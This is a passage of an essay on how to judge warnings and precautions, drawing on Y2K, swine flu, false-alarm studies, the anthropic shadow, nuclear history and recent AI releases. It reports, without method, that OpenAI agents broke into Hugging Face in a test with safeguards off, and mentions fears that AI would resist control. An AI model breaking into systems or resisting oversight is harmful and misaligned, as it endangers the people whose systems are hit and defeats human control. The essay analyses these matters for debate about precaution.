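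Deane's asbestos warning does not show how often such warnings turn out to be right. Asbestos work was one of four dusty trades she singled out that year, and inspectors and doctors have written many other warnings since. The European Environment Agency started with hazards it already knew were serious and worked backwards to the first person who had noticed them, a method that can usually find someone who predicted the disaster.

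### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume that drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in four works.

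They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that it did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67 per cent. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national agencies, and finally at journal articles. A count of their full list gives these totals:

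| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

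The genuine false alarms were saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976; official reluctance to allow irradiated food; and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. The blight returned but did far less damage than it had the year before.

Hansen and Tickner's count is too sensitive to its definitions to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Scientists rarely prove that something is harmless. At the time of the chapter, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had judged only one substance "probably not carcinogenic". A suspicion can therefore stay on the unsettled list for decades without any good evidence of harm. Excluding the 24 cases that failed for other reasons leaves 64. Of these, 4 (about 6 per cent) would be false alarms if all the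 unsettled dangers turned out to be real, and 36 (56 per cent) if none did.

The 28 "real" risks are also open to challenge. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers sometimes called a risk real because nobody had found a safe level of exposure, or because regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. By those standards, he argues, even a risk that doesn't exist could be counted as real.

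Even a perfect count of false alarms would not measure how often officials overreacted. Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm excludes a rule that spends a fortune on a tiny but real danger, though such a rule is an overreaction. They also argue that officials had good reasons at the time to put a warning label on saccharin and to vaccinate against swine flu. If so, those false alarms were not overreactions.

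Whether to count the MMR scare depends on the question being asked. Hansen and Tickner studied regulation, and no regulator restricted the vaccine, so they had reason to leave it out. But British parents acted on the alarm and vaccination rates fell, so anyone asking how often public fears are justified has to count it.

The researchers' sympathies may have influenced some of these judgments. Hansen was on the editorial team of the 2013 volume, and Tickner had reviewed the 2001 one, so both were close to a project about ignored warnings. They admit that others might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone could try. Many of the people who had dismissed the 88 cases also had strong views, and some made large mistakes, such as calling global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer false alarms. The study's firmest result is that published lists of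 false alarms contain many real dangers.

### What both lists leave out

Suppose that experts issue 1,000 warnings, 100 of them about real dangers. People act in time on 70 of those and miss the other 30. They also act on 100 of the 900 false warnings and ignore 800. One warning in ten was right, and people heeded most of those. But readers of a humorist's book about the 900 failed prophecies would conclude that alarms are nearly always wrong, while readers of a historian's book about the 30 disasters would conclude that nobody ever listens.

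Real examples of both false alarms and ignored warnings are easy to find. People repeat confident prophecies that failed because they are funny, and disasters are well documented through inquests, lawsuits and official inquiries. When people heed a warning and nothing happens, there is much less to write about, and outsiders may struggle to tell the success from a false alarm, as with the Y2K computer bug. Some successes are recorded, and PreventionWeb counts five stories in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that show the benefits of acting quickly. But nobody has taken a fair sample of all warnings, and doing so would be hard. A researcher would have to decide, for example, whether to count a thousand articles about overpopulation as a single warning or as separate ones.

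### Coffee, volcanoes and base rates

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained in 2024 that people kept citing a single unfounded fear as an argument about AI. They would tell him that people once worried about coffee and coffee was fine, so AI would be fine too. He answers that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. One unfounded fear shows only that fears are sometimes unfounded.

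Alexander tries to repair the argument but can't find a version that works. Overpopulation doesn't belong on the list if the point is that most technologies turn out well, because it isn't a technology. Most of the other fears don't support the claim that the world never ends, because they were about many people dying, which has happened often. A rule such as "assume it's another panic" would be useful only if panics were more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has shown that they are. Examples that somebody went looking for are also almost no evidence, because they could be found whether panics were common or rare.

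He admits that his own side argues the same way. He used to like the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. But Rutherford's mistake is no better evidence that superintelligence is possible than the false alarm about coffee is that AI is safe.

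An earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), considers what happens when nearly all past alarms really were false. A queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly follow a rule of always saying the volcano won't erupt. Because the rule is right in 999 years out of 1,000, the queen promotes the advisers who follow it and punishes the honest ones. When the volcano eventually erupts, nobody at court has been watching it. At those odds, there is a 61 per cent chance of going 500 years without an eruption, so the court could seem well run for centuries.

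The rule also makes people overconfident. The queen might start out 99.9 per cent sure that there will be no eruption, hear the same opinion from several experts, and become 99.999 per cent sure. If the experts are only repeating the rule, she has learned nothing, but she now thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If her threshold for evacuating the island was 1 in 10,000, she would stay when she should leave.

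The best reply is that people hear far more alarms than they can investigate, so they need a starting estimate of how likely each one is to be real. The share of similar alarms that proved real is a sensible estimate. Alexander agrees that the sceptical rule is nearly always right, but he criticises experts who follow it when their job is to find the exceptions. As with the radar operator's blips, the rarer real dangers are, the stronger the evidence for a new one has to be, though a low base rate doesn't settle whether the alarm is false. A frightening essay is weak evidence, because people write frightening essays about false alarms too.

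This reply still needs a reason to call the alarms similar. The demand for scary stories helps explain why we hear so many alarms, but it applies to true ones too. Neglect of adaptation is a better reason because it explains why a forecast would fail. The famine forecasters were wrong because farmers and families had decades to respond. People who fear losing control of AI argue that there may be no time to respond, or that the AI would resist. If they are right, we can learn very little about AI from the failed famine forecasts. If AI's dangers will develop slowly and visibly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the comparison is much better.

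### The model that OpenAI held back

AI has its own short record of alarms, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing it with coffee or famine. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI was concerned that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

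Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time while outside researchers studied them. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

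The digital-rights group EFF had criticised OpenAI at the start for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

This looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was an early warning about language models in general. In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would grow. In May 2024 it reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though none had gained much of an audience. The delay is harder to call an overreaction, because few people needed GPT-2 urgently and so C, the cost of the precaution, was low. But e, the share of the harm that the delay could prevent, was also low, because other researchers could build a copy, as OpenAI knew.

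Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one with GPT-2. People cited that example in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because the model was skilled at hacking. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2.

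The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the resemblance was damning. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that several people who wrote the 2019 announcement, including Dario Amodei, now worked at Anthropic, and he accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release". The Decoder emphasised that the dangers had been hypothetical in 2019, whereas Mythos had already found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, answered that an earlier Anthropic model had found more than 500 such flaws, so the ability was not new. On one cybersecurity test, however, Mythos scored 83.1 per cent and the earlier model 66.6, so Mythos failed about half as often. A company can hype a real danger, and the flaws Mythos found are much better evidence about it than anything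 OpenAI did in 2019.

Later accounts have also exaggerated the alarm over GPT-2. The Decoder puts the phrase "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, but OpenAI's announcement didn't use it and was much more tentative.

### Predicting what AI can do and predicting what it will do to us

People who expected AI to stop improving have a poor record. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, about the method behind modern AI. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm within about three months. Marcus has done better at predicting particular weaknesses. Before GPT-4 came out, he correctly predicted that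 it would still make things up.

Forecasters, as well as sceptics, underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it solved 50 per cent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined OpenAI and quit after losing confidence in its approach to safety, did much better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI's future. He expected a surge of excitement about chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and useful AI assistants by 2026. Some of his dates were too late. In his story, AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta built a system that played it well in 2022.

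Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into rival ideological territories, and nothing so clear-cut has happened. Many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and his forecast became famous because so much of it came true, just as other prophecies became famous because they failed. Its success is good evidence that somebody could foresee the progress of AI, but weaker evidence that he will be right next time.

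Geoffrey Hinton misjudged how AI would affect the demand for radiologists. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still wanted radiologists, who also do much other work.

The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause is harder to judge. It warned that AI was starting to compete with people at general tasks, which has proved right. It also warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but gave no dates or probabilities. The laboratories didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed in the next six months, but this doesn't refute the letter, which never predicted one. Amodei's later view that a pause in 2023 would have been premature is a judgment about timing. However, AI's rapid progress doesn't prove that the signatories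 were right about its dangers.

AI can cause a disaster by hacking only if it is able to hack and somebody then misuses it or loses control of it. Suppose that in 2021 a sceptic saw a 20 per cent chance that AI would become a skilled hacker by 2026, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it did. His estimate of the overall chance of disaster was 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent. Once AI had the skill, he should have raised that estimate to 10 per cent, even if he had learned nothing new about how dangerous the skill was.

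Sceptics who felt safe because they expected AI to stay weak therefore have good reason to worry more than they did. The same record gives much less reason for added worry to people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to keep improving but thought people could keep it under control. The break-in at Hugging Face matters more to their view than any exam result.

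## Why an avoided disaster settles little

When people act on a warning and nothing happens, either the warning was false or the action worked. Successful prevention removes the visible evidence that anyone needed it, a problem known as the **preparedness paradox**. Suppose the river town builds a higher levee and stays dry that spring. Engineers can find out whether the town needed the extra height by measuring how far up the levee the water came. Most precautions leave no such evidence, so the people who supported them and the people who opposed them can both treat the absence of a disaster as proof that they were right.

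### How much a quiet outcome tells us

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much anyone should learn from the quiet:

P(real | quiet) = P(real) × P(quiet | real) / [P(real) × P(quiet | real) + P(false) × P(quiet | false)]

P(quiet | real) is the chance that nothing happens if the threat is real. Nothing happens when the threat is false, so P(quiet | false) is 1.

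Suppose people prepare for 100 threats, 50 of them real, and preparation prevents a real disaster 90 per cent of the time. No disaster happens in the 50 false cases or in 45 of the real ones. So when no disaster happens, the chance that the threat was real is 45 in 95, or about 47 per cent. That is only slightly below the initial 50 per cent, so the absence of a disaster tells us almost nothing about whether the threat was real.

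Now suppose nobody prepares, and a real threat passes harmlessly only 10 per cent of the time. The 50 false threats still pass harmlessly, but only 5 real ones do, so the chance that a harmless outcome came from a real threat falls to 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent. To find out whether a precaution was necessary, it therefore helps to look at places that went without it.

But those places have to be comparable. If they quietly took precautions of their own, or had less to lose, a real threat might have left them unharmed 60 per cent of the time. Their escape would then lower the probability that the threat was real only to 38 per cent. The quality of the preparations matters too. If they would have stopped only 30 per cent of real disasters, a quiet outcome lowers the probability to 23 per cent, even in a place that prepared. A critic who thinks officials prepared badly can therefore treat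 the quiet outcome as stronger evidence against the threat than one who thinks they prepared well.

### The year 2000 problem

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99. A year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Some programs would carry on regardless, some would fill databases with nonsense and some would stop, and it was very hard to predict which. The historian Loeb (2026) recounts in *New Initials, Old Issues* that the programmer Robert Bemer urged caution about two-digit years in 1971 and warned in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. The problem, known as Y2K, got serious attention only in the mid-1990s.

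The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, put the world total at about $200 billion in an interview (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). Other estimates ran as high as $600 billion. The total is hard to estimate partly because many organisations bought new computers that they would have needed within a few years anyway.

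Hundreds of failures came to light in the weeks after 1 January 2000. An American satellite intelligence system broke down, $50 million of Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A boiler pump failed in the far east of Russia, and 8,900 people lost their heating. The Senate committee could not verify every report or confirm that the date change had caused the failures, but it judged that none had caused serious disruption. It also concluded that the spending had been necessary.

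In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from those who did little to prepare. Italy repaired only critical systems, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Some Italian courthouse computers failed and a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, but there was no national breakdown. Small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, a policy called "fix on failure", and saved advance repairs for the few critical systems that had to run without interruption.

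Defenders of the spending reply that these were not really unprepared cases. Koskinen pointed out that power and telephone systems in many poorer countries were not digital, so little could go wrong with them. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that places with older machines should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old software.

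The better reply from defenders of the Y2K work is that countries that started late borrowed what others had learned. When the work began, nobody knew whether lifts would stop. Engineers found after about a year of testing that they wouldn't, so countries that started late could ignore them. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that the cost of repairing a line of business software fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents. Quiggin asks why Australia could not have waited and borrowed too. Perhaps it could have, but if every country had waited, there would have been no test results to borrow. This reply is a good defence of the United States, which went first, but it does little to defend the countries that followed closely behind.

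Borrowing probably doesn't explain everything. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's spending index, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center attributed the gap to late starts, greater dependence on computers in some countries, and differences in how visible the costs were. But it acknowledged that early and late starters had fared about equally well.

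The date change was less calm than it seemed. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reported that the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, told the Senate that people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures. Thirty-two countries recorded no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. But the hidden failures support Quiggin's case as much as his opponents'. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Defenders thought this showed how widespread the fault was, while Quiggin thought it showed that most firms could fix a failure after it happened.

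Tests on computers that nobody had yet repaired are better evidence than the calm that followed. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had gone through thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 per cent would have stopped. Koskinen was hardly a neutral witness, but Quiggin also finds the original claim about large, old business computers plausible. Quiggin objects to extending it to personal computers, fax machines and every device with a chip in it. He was right about chips. In early 1999 experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail, but tests in the last quarter of the year pointed to 0.001 per cent.

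So the two readings largely concern different parts of the spending. Banks and government payment systems had a real fault, and nobody could have repaired millions of lines of code in a weekend, so the spending on them looks proportionate. Checking every small firm and every lift is harder to defend, particularly by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that about a third of failures would occur that year, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, but by mid-year no critical system had failed. Quiggin published his doubts in 1999, so he wasn't relying on hindsight.

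AI developers can create unprepared cases by testing models with the safeguards off. OpenAI had switched off safeguards before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in is good evidence that the models could do damage without them, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards would have prevented it. Loeb draws a different lesson from Y2K, which he considers a challenge that people met successfully. He advises people to worry less about AI ending the world and more about how banks, telephone networks and power companies are coming to depend on it. That advice holds up even if Quiggin is right that the Y2K repairs were poor value, because society's dependence on computers was real either way.

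### The epidemic that never came

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza after leaving his sickbed for a training march. Laboratories found a swine-type virus in him and several other recruits, and blood tests later suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught it. Scientists had reason to be alarmed, because the virus was passing from person to person and resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. But only one soldier had died, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base.

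On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. The injections began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Officials suspended the programme in December because some of those people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. In a 1979 national study, Schonberger and colleagues counted 532 people who had developed the syndrome after vaccination, some of whom would have developed it anyway. They put the added risk at slightly under 1 in 100,000, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

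The epidemic never came, and in this case vaccination was not the reason. About four in five Americans never had the injection, and most of the world had no vaccination programme against the virus. The southern hemisphere had gone through a whole winter before the first American was vaccinated. Because no epidemic occurred even in these unprotected populations, nobody seriously doubts that this was a false alarm, which is how Hansen and Tickner classified it.

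Whether it was also an overreaction depends on what officials could have known in 1976. The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their report, criticised how officials had made their decisions but did not blame them for taking the virus seriously. According to the report, experts had been too confident in theories built on thin evidence and had not put probabilities on their fears. Nobody had questioned their reasoning hard enough, or thought enough about how a failure would affect the credibility of public health agencies.

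Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism is that officials decided more in March than they had to. Manufacturers had to start at once to have any vaccine ready by the autumn, but the decision to inject people could have waited. Officials treated the two as one decision and did not settle in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. As a result, the programme kept going as months passed without a second outbreak.

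Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited. They considered this but worried that influenza would cross the country faster than health workers could vaccinate people. That fear was reasonable in March but much less so by October, because the virus had had eight months to spread and hadn't. Making the vaccine was probably a sound decision that turned out to be unnecessary, but injecting 40 million healthy people with it looks like an overreaction, even judged without knowledge of the later Guillain-Barré cases.

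### How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

Everyone who judges Ford's decision now knows how it turned out, which makes it hard to judge fairly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave students a short account of the background to a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group what had happened, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the background. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, compared with 57 per cent among those told the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent.

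Telling people to set aside what they know does not remove hindsight bias. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, participants who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they didn't, but their answers were still closer to those of people who knew it than to those of people who didn't.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The students later had to recall or reconstruct their estimates. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had (67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months).

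The bias was weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57 per cent mostly remembered their estimates as lower than they were, which is close to what chance would produce. Avoided disasters are events that didn't happen, so this suggests that people are more likely to exaggerate how predictable a disaster was than how predictable a quiet year was. High estimates were still somewhat distorted, though. By the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers, somebody who had given an event an 80 per cent chance would remember giving it about 57 per cent if it didn't happen. So a person who was badly frightened of Y2K in 1999 may sincerely recall having been only a little worried.

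Even people who know the relevant probabilities judge a decision partly by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of such patients die from the operation. The patient recovered in one version of the story and died in another. The students had all the information the doctor had, so the result was no evidence of the decision's quality. They still rated the decision nearly a point lower, on a seven-point scale, when the patient died. Students who were asked generally said that outcomes should not count in such judgments.

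After a precaution, people may not even agree on whether the outcome was good. The quiet new year in 2000 looked like a triumph to the programmers who had worked for it and a waste to people who saw only the bill. Koskinen complained that "the only way to be a hero" would have been for half the world to stop and then start again, according to American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality*. Quiggin thinks those who pushed for repairs were in the easier position, because they could always attribute the calm to their own work, while anyone who had argued for waiting would have been blamed for a failure. Both may be right, since caution protected managers from blame but earned them little gratitude.

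Experts also protect their opinions by being selective about what they believe nearly happened. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics about moments when history might have gone differently. They tended to accept that something had almost happened when this supported their theory or excused a failed forecast, and to reject the idea when it threatened their theory. For example, specialists who had wrongly expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union were inclined to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

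Forecasters who say a failed prediction almost came true are sometimes right, since a coup can come close to succeeding. But people can apply a double standard, accepting that an outcome was close only when this suits their views. Any AI incident that stops short of disaster can be called a near miss by someone who expects a catastrophe, or proof that the system worked by someone who doesn't. The same problem affects arguments about nuclear crises that ended without a war. An expert's opinion that disaster was close is therefore weak evidence unless it goes against what she already believed.

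### Disasters that would leave no witnesses

People can at least argue about Y2K and swine flu because they would have been around to notice if things had gone badly. Nobody could look back on a disaster that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are. The paper mostly discusses natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth within the last million years, because we would not exist if one had.

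Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. People who look back from the end of the period must either have had no catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P, or have had one and survived it, which has a probability of PQ. For those people, the chance that a catastrophe lies in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption was 50 per cent, and humanity had a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. The formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the threat that nobody prepared for, with survival in place of a lucky escape. Ćirković and colleagues divide the true probability by this result to get an "overconfidence" factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival, Q, approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and they conclude that we should put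 no confidence in historical estimates of how often events certain to cause extinction occur.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts the formula but thinks the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Survivors do tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but a long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel out.

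To check this, suppose eruptions occur in either one generation out of two or one out of eleven, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. They have lasted 22 generations and find traces of two eruptions.

| | One generation in 2 | One generation in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 22 generations | about 2 in a million | 15% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly two eruptions | 28% | 2% |

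Ćirković and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, which favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1. Thomas points out that the top row favours the lower rate by nearly 80,000 to 1. Together, the two rows favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. The rate in the survivors' own record is exactly one in eleven.

The usual argument for the anthropic shadow is an analogy with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Thomas answers that our situation is different, because the holes in a net normally have nothing to do with the fish in the pond, whereas our long survival depends heavily on how often disasters kill everyone on Earth. He asks us to imagine a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She would have survived to see such a disaster, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she would estimate the rate of eruptions from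 the record as usual. People on Earth have the same record, so they should reach the same estimate.

This seems right for the simple model, though Thomas acknowledges that it depends on how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, which philosophers dispute. His reassurance also requires a long record and a fairly steady rate. Asteroids have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, but nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and capable AI agents for only a few.

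## Nuclear weapons, gene splicing, social media and Covid-19 as precedents

The nuclear age is too short for us to know how often such powerful weapons lead to disaster, but people on both sides of the AI debate still draw lessons from it, as they do from gene splicing, social media and Covid-19. The main events in all four cases are fairly well established, but people disagree about what they mean for decisions about AI now.

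### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb, and their warnings, including Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. In 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept their own research small. In November 1944 American intelligence officers captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg and learned how far behind Germany was. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards, because he thought the reason for the work had gone. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

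The fear of a German bomb turned out to be mistaken, but that doesn't make the Manhattan Project an overreaction. In 1942 American officials had little way of knowing that Germany had given up on building a bomb. By the end of 1944 they did know, and anyone who wanted to continue the project needed a different reason, such as ending the war with Japan.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, offering to give up its nuclear monopoly. An international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have surrendered its bombs once controls were in place. Among the reasons the plan failed, Hatz lists Soviet suspicion that it would preserve American dominance, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring in Washington. Some American policymakers thought they could keep the monopoly indefinitely,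 as Vermeer notes, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The next big alarm came after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, when American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". Then American satellites photographed the launch sites, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, but it still built a thousand Minuteman missiles.

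Nuclear war may have been close several times. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, though he later admitted he hadn't been sure. Sceptics point out that Petrov could not order a launch and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack.

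If the risk of nuclear war had been a steady 1 per cent a year, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of no such war since 1945. As with other rare dangers, the absence of nuclear war so far doesn't show who is right about the risk.

Governments eventually founded the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, in 1957, restricted nuclear weapons tests in 1963 and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. In the 1960s Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer reports that only ten have ever built one, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

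People who favour caution about AI see in nuclear history an arms race fuelled by mistakes, several disasters avoided partly by luck, and agreements that would have been more useful had they come sooner. They conclude that governments should negotiate limits on AI before there is a crisis. The history is stronger evidence that early limits would be useful than that governments can agree on them in time. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in keeping the bomb from everyone else. If so, an early treaty on AI would have to succeed without the conditions that produced the nuclear one.

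The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The IAEA took more than a decade to create, and several prominent people in the early nuclear age believed that nobody could stop the bomb from spreading. Many people nevertheless accept the simple account and assume that AI regulation must wait for a similar shock. Röhrlich also observes that governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. Expecting an "IAEA for AI" to be watertight therefore means expecting more than the IAEA achieved.

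The same history also gives reason to be wary of alarm. Fears of a German bomb and of a missile gap were both mistaken, and both led governments to build more weapons. Someone who fears a rival country's AI may regard building faster as the cautious choice, as Roosevelt's advisers did, while someone who fears the technology itself will want everyone to slow down. Both can cite the nuclear precedent to argue that they are guarding against the worst.

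### The fear of reactors

After accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, fear of nuclear technology also led several countries to cancel reactors or close them early. Coal often took their place, and it kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels.

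*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimates that Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In 2005, a group of UN agencies projected that radiation from Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. On those figures, about four years of the German closures would cause as many deaths as the worst reactor accident in history, although estimates for Chernobyl that include people with lower exposure are much higher.

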